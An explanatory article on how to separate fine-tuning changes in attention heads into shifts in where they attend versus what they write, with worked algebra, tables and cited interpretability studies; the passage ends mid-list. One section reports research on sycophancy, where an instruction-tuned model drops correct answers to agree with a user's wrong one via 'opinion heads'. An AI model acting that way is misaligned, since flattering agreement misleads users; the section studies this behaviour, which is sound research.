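# Separating changes in where fine-tuned attention heads attend from changes in what they write

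## What do the two parts of an attention head do, and what does it mean to say that fine-tuning amplifies?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text to produce the base model. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, trains the base model further so that it answers questions or follows instructions. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which move information from one token to another through many small components called attention heads.

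Fine-tuning can change an attention head in two ways. The head may attend to different tokens, or it may change what it writes from the same tokens, either in content or in strength. The two changes can have the same effect on the model's answer. The difference between them matters for the common claim that fine-tuning mostly amplifies mechanisms the base model already had.

Fine-tuning usually runs in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for any of these stages by keeping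 the original weight matrices fixed and training only a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) uses Tulu-3, an openly released model trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base model with SFT, DPO and RL, in that order. Each stage has a public checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, so a researcher can compare the same head before and after.

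### The residual stream and the head formula

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It starts out representing the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. They "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector.

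After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Since every component writes by addition, the logits are a sum too, with one term for each head and each MLP, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show. (The sum is exact only if one treats the rescaling before the last step as a constant.)

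Four learned matrices define an attention head: query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$). Below, the head computes its output at position $i$, and $x_j$ is its input from the residual stream at position $j$.

1. The query matrix turns $x_i$ into a short vector, the query. The key matrix turns the input at each position up to and including $i$ into a key of the same length, typically 64 or 128 numbers.
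2. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of their length, gives each source token a score.
3. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern at position $i$.
4. The value matrix turns each source input into a value vector, and the output matrix maps that back to the size of the residual stream.

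The head's output at position $i$ is then

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,c_j,\qquad c_j=W_O W_V x_j .$$

The vector $c_j$ is the content of token $j$: what the head would write if it gave that token all of its attention. The weights come from

$$A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query. The query and key matrices appear in the second formula and nowhere in the first except through $A_{ij}$. The value and output matrices appear only in $c_j$. So, for given inputs, one can change $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as much as one likes without touching the content, and change $W_V$ and $W_O$ without touching the weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice, and the second run reuses the attention patterns recorded in the first.

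The matrices also affect the head's computation only in pairs. For example, doubling every entry of $W_V$ and halving every entry of $W_O$ changes nothing about what the head computes. It therefore makes more sense to describe a head as two circuits than as four matrices. The query-key (QK) circuit determines the attention pattern, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head writes from each attended token.

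The QK and OV circuits of a real head can do clearly separate jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps with rhymed verse. When a line ends in "gleam", the head attends back to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sounds, while its OV circuit only copies the line break it attends to, by promoting a line break as the next token. If fine-tuning made this head handle more distant rhymes, the change could be entirely in the QK circuit.

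The formula leaves out some details of real models, but most of these omissions leave the separation intact. Elhage and colleagues ignore bias terms and layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before a head reads it; here $x_j$ can stand for the rescaled input. Many current models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that attention scores then depend on positional information that is not in the residual stream. In the standard version, though, the rotation affects only queries and keys, so it belongs with the attention pattern.

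A more serious complication is that the inputs $x_j$ contain whatever earlier layers wrote. Luger and colleagues traced a case in the same model where a head attended strongly (a weight of 0.87) from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an ordinary "a" earlier in the text. It did so because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The earlier head's OV circuit had shaped the later head's attention pattern. A head's QK and OV circuits are therefore separate given its inputs, but a change in what one head writes can change where a later head attends, even if fine-tuning never altered the later head's matrices.

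### Directions and projections

A direction in the residual stream is a vector $d$ of length one with as many entries as the stream. Interpretability researchers assume that models store many properties as directions, so that the further the stream extends along $d$, the more strongly the property is present. This assumption has held up well, though not universally. The projection of a vector onto $d$ is its dot product with $d$. It is large when the vector points along $d$, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when the vector points the other way.

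One way to choose a direction is to take a token's vector from the unembedding matrix. Projecting a head's output onto it measures how much the head directly promotes that token, up to the length of the token's unembedding vector. Another way is to subtract average activations, the vectors inside a running model, in one condition from those in another. Gupta and colleagues did this for the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B and its base, at a single early layer, using multiple-choice questions whose prompts hinted at a wrong option. Adding the resulting vector to the base model as it ran was enough to reproduce the SFT model's tendency to follow the hints. On 120 test items, the altered base model picked the hinted option 87% of the time, against 78% for the SFT model, while a random direction did not raise the rate. But the vector did not reproduce the SFT model's accuracy. Without hints, the altered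 base model answered only 40% of the items correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT model.

Projecting a head's output is easy because the output is a sum:

$$d\cdot h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,(d\cdot c_j).$$

Each source token contributes the product of two numbers, the attention it receives and the projection of its content. Kamath and colleagues use this product to measure how much a head passes from one feature to another, and the pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* (2025) computes it token by token for the direction of the predicted word. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) splits what a head writes from each token into a part aligned with the answer and a part perpendicular to it. It proves that the resulting score reduces to one based on attention weights alone when the OV output is the same at every position. This is a strong condition, because heads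 are interesting mostly for writing different things from different tokens.

### The amplification reading and its rival

The amplification reading is the claim that fine-tuning makes a head write more strongly along a direction the base model already represents, rather than building a new mechanism. This requires that the direction carry the same information in both models, and that later layers in the base model already use it in the same way. In the simplest case, the new content is the old content multiplied by a single number greater than one, $c_j' = \lambda c_j$.

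*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the general idea. It compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions on the task of remembering which object is in which box, and concludes that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" how the model works.

The rival reading is that fine-tuning builds something new. The head might write content that it never wrote in the base model, along a direction the base model did not use for that purpose, or components that previously played no part might join in. Prakash and colleagues have evidence for this too. The box-tracking circuit they found in the base model contained 72 heads, while in the two descendants tuned on arithmetic it contained 175, roughly the old heads plus about a hundred more. Jain and colleagues (2024), in experiments on synthetic tasks that *TuCo*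 (2025) summarises, found that fine-tuning put "wrappers" on top of capabilities from pretraining. Wrappers don't fit neatly into either reading, because the old capability survives intact beneath a new piece.

Coarse measurements may also miss new structure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), activations before and after SFT pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity (1 means identical direction) above 0.96 throughout. The paper also used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The similarity between the rewritten activations fell as low as 0.557. This is evidence that SFT changed the activations, but it doesn't establish that SFT created new content. The dictionary came from the pretrained model, and a small change in an activation can switch one of its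 entries on or off, so the rewritten versions may exaggerate the change.

People usually state both readings without distinguishing the attention pattern from the content. "Writes more strongly" could mean that the head's total output along $d$ has grown, or that it writes more along $d$ per unit of attention. Only the second is a claim about the OV circuit.

### The same increase by two routes

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds "I think the answer is B." A head attends from the last position, where the answer will begin, to the "B" in the user's remark, and writes along a direction $d$ that represents "the user favours B". We will use invented numbers and assume that every other token's content has zero projection onto $d$, so that only the user's opinion contributes to what the head writes along $d$.

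| | Attention to the opinion | Content projected onto $d$ | Head's output along $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, attends more | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned, writes more | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |

Fine-tuning has doubled the head's output in both of the lower rows. In the first, the head's attention to the opinion doubles while what it writes stays the same, which is a pattern shift. In the second, its attention is unchanged but it writes twice as much, which is a content shift, specifically a rescaling. A mixture of the two is also possible, since an attention of 0.25 with a projection of 8 would also give 2. Later layers receive only the sum, so they can't separate the two factors, and neither can a researcher who measures only the head's output.

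Heads of roughly this kind exist. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abandoned a correct answer to agree with a user's wrong one. They replaced the outputs of four "opinion heads" at the last position with those heads' outputs on the same question without the user's opinion. The model then agreed with the user on 13.5% of the questions, down from 100%.

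The opinion heads seem to write a pointer to the option the user favours, which later heads resolve, so "copying" describes them only loosely. When Chen and colleagues transplanted an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about one-fifth as much as the output of a head that retrieves answers did. The direction to project onto is therefore one for the user's preference, because projecting onto the unembedding direction for the letter B would miss most of what the head contributes.

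Changing attention alone can affect how far a model follows such a remark. Gupta and colleagues multiplied the attention to the user's hint by 0.1 in every layer of Gemma-2-2b, without changing any weights, and removed 75% of the wrong answers that the hint had added. This doesn't show whether fine-tuning also works by changing attention. Chen and colleagues found that restoring one of the ten strongest opinion heads to its no-opinion output undid, on average, 11.6% of the shift towards the user's answer in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 5.1% for the same heads in the base model. They describe this as post-training amplifying the heads. But they intervened on each head's whole output, after attention and content have been multiplied together, so the change in either of the table's lower rows could explain why the effect more than doubled.

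## How is a change in a head's output divided between where it attends and what it writes?

Chen and colleagues' result could come from a change in where the head attends or in what it writes. But anyone with both checkpoints can run the same prompt through each model, record the head's attention pattern and content separately, and use simple algebra to divide the change in the head's output between them.

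### Pattern, content and interaction

Take one head at one position. Let $A^0_j$ be the attention it gives to token $j$ in the base model and $c^0_j$ the content of that token, and let $A^1_j$ and $c^1_j$ be the same quantities in the fine-tuned model. The head's output is $\sum_j A^0_j c^0_j$ before fine-tuning and $\sum_j A^1_j c^1_j$ after it, or $A^0C^0$ and $A^1C^1$ for short. Writing each new quantity as the old one plus a change, and multiplying out, gives

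$$A^1C^1-A^0C^0=\underbrace{(A^1-A^0)\,C^0}_{\text{pattern term}}+\underbrace{A^0\,(C^1-C^0)}_{\text{content term}}+\underbrace{(A^1-A^0)(C^1-C^0)}_{\text{interaction term}}.$$

The pattern term is the change in the head's output that would result from combining its new attention with its old content. The content term is the change that would result from combining its new content with its old attention. The interaction term is the part that arises only when both change together. The three terms add up exactly to the total change, both for whole output vectors and for their projections onto a direction.

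Suppose a head attends to two tokens, the user's stated opinion and one other. Fine-tuning changes its attention from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4), and the projected content of the two tokens from (5, 0) to (7.5, 0). The second token contributes nothing, so every possible combination fits in a small table:

| Head's output along $d$ | Base content | Fine-tuned content |
|---|---|---|
| Base pattern | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 | 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 |
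| Fine-tuned pattern | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 |

The output rises by 3.5, from 1.0 to 4.5. The pattern term is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, the content term is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the remaining 1.0 is the interaction. Neither checkpoint produces 3.0 or 1.5 by itself, so a researcher has to get these values by running one model with the other's patterns or content.

Attention weights sum to one in both models, so the changes in attention sum to zero. The pattern term therefore depends only on differences in content between tokens, and adding the same vector to every token's content does not change it. Likewise, if fine-tuning adds one fixed vector to every token's content, the interaction is zero and the whole effect of that addition is in the content term. The interaction along $d$ is large when attention has moved towards the tokens whose content changed most.

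Leaving out the interaction can make predictions of an edit's effect much less accurate. In *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026) derived the same three terms for edits inside a single model. They replaced the stored keys and values of short spans of text with those from a paired prompt, in two small Qwen2.5 models, and predicted how far the edit would move the model's answer. Without the interaction, the average error was more than nine times as large in all six settings. On a retrieval task, with the larger model and the deepest layer, the average error rose from 0.008 to 0.108.

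Those were wholesale replacements, and fine-tuning may change a given head much less. When both changes are small, the interaction shrinks roughly with the square of their size, so making both a tenth as large leaves about a hundredth of the interaction. Measurement is needed to tell whether the changes in a particular fine-tuned head are small enough for this to hold.

### Which part gets the interaction?

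The interaction belongs to neither part, so any two-way split depends on which change is made first. In the example, changing the pattern first raises the output from 1.0 to 3.0, and then changing the content raises it to 4.5. This order attributes 2.0 of the increase to the pattern and 1.5 (43%) to the content. Changing the content first attributes only 0.5 (14%) to the content and 3.0 to the pattern.

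Both answers are correct. Adding the new content to the base model's head would change its output by 0.5, while removing it from the fine-tuned model's head would reduce that head's output by 1.5.

Averaging the two orders gives 2.5 for the pattern and 1.0 for the content. This treats the parts equally, and the shares add up to the total change of 3.5. But each share includes half of the interaction, so the averages don't show how much the two changes depend on each other. Here, the content change has three times as much effect once the pattern has changed. A head with a pattern term of 2.5, a content term of 1.0 and no interaction would get the same averages, even though its two changes work independently. It is better to report all three terms and treat the average as a summary.

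Percentages don't make sense when the terms have different signs. Suppose attention to the opinion falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while its projected content grows from 5 to 7.5. The output falls from 3.0 to 1.5, with a pattern term of −2.0, a content term of +1.5 and an interaction of −1.0. The pattern shift would account for 133% of the fall. The raw numbers are clearer because they show that the head writes more per unit of attention but attends so much less that its output halves.

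The same problem affects activation patching, the standard technique of replacing a component's activation in one run with its value from another. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions of patching. Restoring a head's normal activation in a run on an altered prompt measures its effect without its interaction with the rest of the model, while putting the altered activation into a normal run includes that interaction. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ by one word, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of heads, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a task about which person in a sentence receives something, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

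Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a diagnostic because removing it introduces its own errors. Without the interaction, heads that matter only when certain other heads are active score close to zero.

One kind of interaction comes from later layers and vanishes when those layers respond linearly. Another arises inside the head because attention is multiplied by content, so it is present even when the later layers are linear. Measuring the model's final answer combines the two. The split of a head's output along $d$ can therefore differ from the split of the model's behaviour, even when both are correct.

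### Testing for a rescaling

A large content term is compatible with the amplification reading, but in its simplest form that reading also requires one number $\lambda$ to fit every token. One can test this by collecting content vectors from many tokens and prompts and fitting $\lambda$ by least squares:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_j c^0_j\cdot c^1_j}{\sum_j c^0_j\cdot c^0_j},\qquad r_j=c^1_j-\lambda c^0_j .$$

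The slope $\lambda$ gives the change in strength. The residual $r_j$ is the part of the new content that no rescaling of the old content can produce.

The fit has to use whole vectors and many tokens. With one token and one direction, it can't fail, because it only has to find a number that turns one value into another, such as 5 into 7.5.

A small residual isn't enough to establish a rescaling either. Suppose a head writes 0.5 along the direction of interest and 10 along an unrelated one, and fine-tuning changes these to 3 and 10. The old and new content have a cosine similarity of 0.97, in the range that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found for activations before and after SFT. The best slope is 1.01, so the head appears to have hardly changed. Yet what it writes along the direction of interest has grown sixfold, and nearly all of that growth is in the residual.

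The last step is to check whether the residual accounts for the effect, by replacing the fine-tuned content with $\lambda c^0_j$ and measuring how much of the effect remains. In this example the projection would be 0.51 where the fine-tuned head writes 3, so the effect would nearly disappear.

Failing this test rules out a uniform rescaling, but the base head in the example did write a little along the direction $d$, and fine-tuning may have amplified just that component. This can be checked by fitting only the projections, $d\cdot c^1_j$ against $d\cdot c^0_j$, across many tokens. If one slope fits them all, the head writes along $d$ from the same tokens as before, in the same proportions but more strongly. If the head now writes along $d$ from tokens whose projection used to be zero, that content is new.

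### Different changes with the same output

A content shift can do the job of an attention shift. Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, who train only the value matrices of selected heads and only on image tokens, point out an identity that follows from rearranging the head formula. If each token's content is multiplied by its own factor $g_j$, then

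$$\sum_j A_j\,(g_j c_j)=\sum_j (g_j A_j)\,c_j .$$

Doubling the content of one token has the same effect on a head's output as doubling the attention to that token without reducing the attention to the others.

Increasing a head's attention to one token reduces its attention to others, so doubling the attention to a token and doubling its content affect the output differently when the other tokens have nonzero content. With attention of (0.2, 0.8) and projected content of (5, 3), the output is 3.4. Doubling the first token's content raises it to 4.4. Doubling the attention to that token raises it only to 3.8, because the second token loses a quarter of its attention. The two changes had the same effect in the worked example because the second token's content was zero.

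Recording $A$ and $C$ separately will still classify the change correctly as a content shift. But that label can mislead, because an OV circuit that boosts some tokens and leaves others alone is selecting among tokens, which we usually attribute to the attention pattern. This is a good reason to fit a single $\lambda$ for all tokens in the rescaling test, since fitting a separate factor for every token would misclassify this kind of selection as amplification.

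An attention shift can also look like a stronger OV circuit. Heads often give much of their attention to an attention sink, a token from which they write almost nothing, commonly the first token of the text. If the sink's share falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the share left for the other tokens rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If those tokens keep their relative shares, each of their weights doubles, and so does the head's output, even though the OV matrices have not changed.

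When a sink's score falls and the other scores stay fixed, the softmax raises all the other attention weights by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) sets out the same algebra for tokens added to a prompt. As long as the original scores stay fixed, the added tokens scale down all the original attention weights by one factor and preserve their ratios. A drop of about one unit in a sink's score is enough to reduce its share of attention from 0.8 to 0.6.

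Under the three-term formula, the whole increase is a pattern term. From the outputs alone, it looks exactly like a rescaling with a slope of 2, since the output keeps its direction and doubles in length. Comparing attention only among the non-sink tokens also misses the change, because their relative weights are the same as before. It is therefore necessary to report both how much attention leaves the sink and how the non-sink tokens share it.

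Fine-tuning can also sharpen the attention pattern. If it multiplies all of a head's query-key scores by a number $\beta$ greater than one, each attention weight becomes proportional to its old value raised to the power $\beta$. For example, doubling the scores changes weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). The tokens stay in the same order, but the top-weighted token gets a larger share. If only that token has any content along $d$, the head's output along $d$ rises by about a third.

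Sharpening has the opposite effect on a head that mostly attends to a sink. If the attention weights are 0.8 on the sink and 0.2 on a useful token, doubling the attention scores reduces the useful token's weight to about 0.06, and the head's output falls by 71%.

Either a pattern shift or a content shift can amplify an existing mechanism or introduce a new one. A sharpened pattern, for example, comes from scaling up the base model's attention scores. The rescaling test can be adapted to detect this by fitting the new scores as a multiple of the old ones and examining the residual. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output, so the fit should use differences between scores, or equivalently the logarithms of ratios between attention weights.

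### The head's own weights and its inputs

All of this describes what changed at the head without saying that the head's own matrices caused it. The content is $c_j=W_{OV}x_j$, where $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ and $x_j$ is the input that earlier layers have built up. Fine-tuning can change either factor, so the content shift splits in the same way as before:

$$c^1_j-c^0_j=(W^1_{OV}-W^0_{OV})\,x^0_j+W^0_{OV}\,(x^1_j-x^0_j)+(W^1_{OV}-W^0_{OV})(x^1_j-x^0_j).$$

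The terms are a change from the head's own weights, a change inherited from earlier layers, and another interaction. In the worked example, projected content rose from 5 to 7.5. The head's OV circuit may now respond more strongly, or an earlier layer may now mark the user's opinion 1.5 times as strongly and the head may pass this on through its unchanged matrices. The second case would give a clean content shift and pass the rescaling test perfectly, with a slope of 1.5, but it would be wrong to claim that fine-tuning amplified this head, because the change would be in the earlier layer.

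A head in the first layer can inherit changes only from the token embeddings, while deeper heads can also inherit them from the layers before them. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest how much this can matter, although they compared two orderings of a prompt in one model rather than two checkpoints. Reordering a prompt changes each token's position and the context that shapes its representation. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the change in position explained essentially all of the attention response. At layers 14 and 21, altered inputs from earlier layers accounted for 94% to 98% of it.

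Measuring the own-weight change requires comparing the product $W_OW_V$ before and after fine-tuning. If $W_V$ doubled and $W_O$ halved, the head's output would stay the same, but comparing each matrix separately would show changes of 100% and 50%. More generally, the output matrix can undo any invertible transformation of the value vectors. Such large cancellations may be rare in practice, because fine-tuning starts from the base weights and often changes them only slightly, but the product is easy to compute and avoids the problem.

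Even the product may not be specific to one head, because in many current models several heads share the same key and value matrices. Luo and colleagues note that the 28 query heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B share four sets of these matrices, so updating one value matrix changes what seven heads write.

### Query term and key term

A change in the attention pattern comes from a change in the scores, and each score is the dot product of a query and a key. The difference between two scores therefore splits exactly:

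$$s^1_j-s^0_j=\frac{(k^1_j-k^0_j)\cdot q^1+k^0_j\cdot(q^1-q^0)}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

The key term measures the effect of changes at the source token that alter how well it matches the query. The query term measures the effect of changes in the query itself, at the position where the head computes its output. These terms add up in the attention scores but not in the attention weights, because the softmax isn't linear. To find a term's effect on the weights, a researcher has to remove it from the scores and compute the weights again.

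Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made this division in three instruction-tuned models. They added a vector representing a concept to the hidden state at one of ten marked positions in a prompt, without changing the text, and asked the model which position they had altered. They compared this run with an ordinary one. The division was applied to 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, which influence whether the model reports a position at all. In one experiment, they removed the query term or the key term from these heads' scores. In another, they divided the heads' output into a part due to changed attention and a part due to changed values, and removed each part separately. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model still named the right position, for the concepts it locates best.

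| Model | Nothing removed | Without query term | Without key term | Without attention change | Without value change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 43.6 | 32.1 | 38.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7 | 83.1 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 13.9 |

The key term matters more than the query term in every model, and by a wide margin in two of them. The two terms have similar sizes across the whole prompt, but removing the key term changes the attention weights three to seven times as much as removing the query term, so the size of a score change is a poor guide to its importance. The query term is spread thinly over 84 to 93 positions, whereas a change has much more effect when it raises a few scores relative to the rest.

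Zou and colleagues use two-term formulas in both comparisons, so they count the interaction as part of the key term and the value change. They acknowledge that the interaction is not negligible for the scores in Gemma, where the injection changes the query by about a quarter of its length. In Llama, the key and query terms differ by only two percentage points, and the choice of where to count the interaction could plausibly explain that gap.

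The last two columns call for even more caution. In every model, removing the key term does more damage than removing the whole "attention change", even though the key term is only part of what shifts attention. In Gemma, removing the key term lowers the score by 25 points, compared with about 10 for removing the attention change. The interaction probably explains the difference. Subtracting the attention change removes only its effect on the original values, while removing the key term from the scores also stops the head from attending more to the altered values. Judged by the key-term removal, where these heads attend matters a good deal more than the fourth column of percentages suggests.

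Both of Zou and colleagues' runs use the same weights, which makes it safe to compare queries with queries and keys with keys. Between checkpoints it isn't. If fine-tuning doubled all queries and halved all keys, every score would stay the same, yet the formula would report a query term equal to the whole original score and a key term that exactly cancels it. The remedy is again to use the product. With $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$, the score is $x_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j/\sqrt{d_h}$, and to first order its change has three sources:

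$$\Delta s_{ij}\approx\frac{x_i^{0\top}\,\Delta W_{QK}\,x^0_j+\Delta x_i^{\top}\,W^0_{QK}\,x^0_j+x_i^{0\top}\,W^0_{QK}\,\Delta x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

A change in a head's attention scores has three parts. One comes from changes in the head's own weights. The other two are inherited from earlier in the model, one through the input at the position where the head computes its output and one through the input at the source token. An exact decomposition also includes interactions between these changes. In models with rotary position embeddings, a rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so there is a separate product for each distance between tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes attention patterns in this form.

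The attention score is linear in both the query and the key, so one can split it into more terms. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query into the average query and a part specific to the current token, and does the same for the keys. The term that combines the average query with the specific part of the key identifies source tokens that attract attention whatever the current token is. Comparing the terms across two checkpoints could distinguish a sink that no longer attracts attention from a change in how the head matches particular tokens.

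One can also trace an inherited change to its source, because a head's input is the sum of everything earlier components wrote. *Copy Suppression* (2023) splits the attention score of a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small into one contribution from each earlier head and MLP. The head attends to one name in a sentence over another, and the split attributes this preference to earlier heads that wrote that name into the residual stream as a prediction. Strengthening those earlier heads would therefore be enough to shift the layer-10 head's attention pattern.

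## Can attention maps or weight differences show which part changed?

Splitting a head's change into pattern, content and interaction requires recording its patterns and content in both checkpoints. Most published comparisons measure less. Some compare only attention maps, the grids of a head's attention patterns at every position in a text. Others compare only the weight matrices, without examining how the models behave on real text.

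### Attention maps before and after fine-tuning

In an early comparison, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions, separately on seven language-understanding tasks. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they flattened the attention maps from before and after fine-tuning into lists of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between them, averaged over up to 1,000 examples. On every task except detecting duplicate questions, the maps changed most in the last two of the 12 layers. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that these layers encode the task-specific features behind the improvement in scores.

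A large change in the last layers' attention maps doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning changed those layers most. Small changes throughout the network can add up to a large change in those maps, even if fine-tuning altered every layer's weights equally.

Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest weights, and much of BERT's attention goes to special tokens that mark the start of the text and the boundaries between its parts. Kovaleva and colleagues found heads that attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation words after fine-tuning, but those weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens. If a head doubled its attention to "not", the change might matter a good deal to the answer but barely affect the similarity.

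### Large changes with little effect, and the reverse

The pattern term depends on how much content differs between tokens, which an attention map doesn't show. Two invented heads, each attending to two tokens, illustrate how poorly the size of a map change can match the size of its effect. The table uses cosine similarity and another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_j A^0_j\ln(A^0_j/A^1_j)$, which is zero for identical patterns and grows as they diverge.

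| | Attention before | Attention after | Projected content | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Output along $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | (5, 4.8) | 0.72 | 0.34 | 4.94 → 4.86 |
| Head 2 | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.94, 0.06) | (0, 20) | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.4 → 1.2 |

Head 1 changed far more by either measure, but its output along $d$ fell by less than 2% because it moved its attention between tokens with similar content. Head 2 moved 4% of its attention from a sink to a token with a lot of content, and its output tripled.

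Some changes in attention have no effect on a head's output. In BERT, each value vector that a head combines has only 64 numbers, so in a text of 128 tokens there are at least 63 independent ways to redistribute the head's attention without changing its output. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, subtracted the part of each BERT attention map that the value vectors cancel. The remaining "effective attention" looked quite different. On one task, the share of maps with vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to the special tokens, fell from 27.9% to 11.5%.

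When they used effective attention to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, the last two layers still changed most, so the earlier result wasn't just an artefact of attention that cancels out. But effective attention doesn't cleanly measure a pattern shift, because it also depends on the model's value vectors. If fine-tuning changes those vectors, effective attention can change even when the head attends exactly as before. To avoid this, a comparison between checkpoints would have to use the same value vectors for both, and it would still count changes that nearly cancel, like Head 1's.

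### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared the size of attention changes with causal importance. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, with two datasets for each task. They measured attention changes as the KL divergence between each head's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, averaged over the heads in each layer.

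Li and colleagues measured the importance of each edge, a connection from one component to another, with edge attribution patching. This method estimates from gradients how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the edge carried its signal from a corrupted prompt, such as a film review with the sentiment words masked. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges in each fine-tuned model. The models retained at least 90% of their task performance when all other edges contributed nothing. Corrupting the 400 edges cut performance by 79% to 86%, although corrupting 400 random edges also cut it by 44% to 67%.

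Important edges clustered in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were not necessarily the ones with the most important edges, and Li and colleagues describe the size of a change as "only weakly correlated" with causal relevance. They base this on a layer-by-layer comparison of the two distributions and give neither a correlation coefficient nor a count of how many strongly changed heads were also important. For heads, they report only the overlap between important heads and induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. That overlap ranges from 0% to 16.7%, but it doesn't show which heads changed.

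Averaging over a layer could hide the heads that matter. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, so a large change in one head is divided by 32 in the layer's average. The importance scores also include edges to and from MLPs, so a layer can rank highly for reasons unrelated to attention.

More fundamentally, the method measures how important a component is to the fine-tuned model's performance, not how important the component's change was. A head that picks out sentiment words could be indispensable both before and after fine-tuning without having changed at all. Testing whether a change matters requires undoing it and seeing how the model's behaviour is affected, as swaps between checkpoints do.

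The measured changes are much larger in Llama-3.2-1B, where the KL divergence averages about 7 to 10 in the layers, than in Llama-2-7B, where it averages 0 to 1. If a base head gave all its attention to one token, a divergence of 7 would mean that the fine-tuned head gives that token less than a thousandth of its attention. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models have richer features to reuse and so need to change less. But such a large shift in attention would be surprising after two or three passes over at most 36,000 examples, so the figures for the smaller model need replication.

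### Which tokens gain attention?

It is more informative to know which tokens gain attention than how far a map has moved. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B trained with LoRA to score how relevant a document is to a search query. They measured how much of each head's attention went to certain kinds of token pair, excluding attention to the first token because it acts as a sink. They averaged this over 1,000 queries paired with relevant documents, and compared the result with the base model:

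- Document tokens attended more to query tokens in layers 8 to 22.
- Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell from layer 20 onwards.
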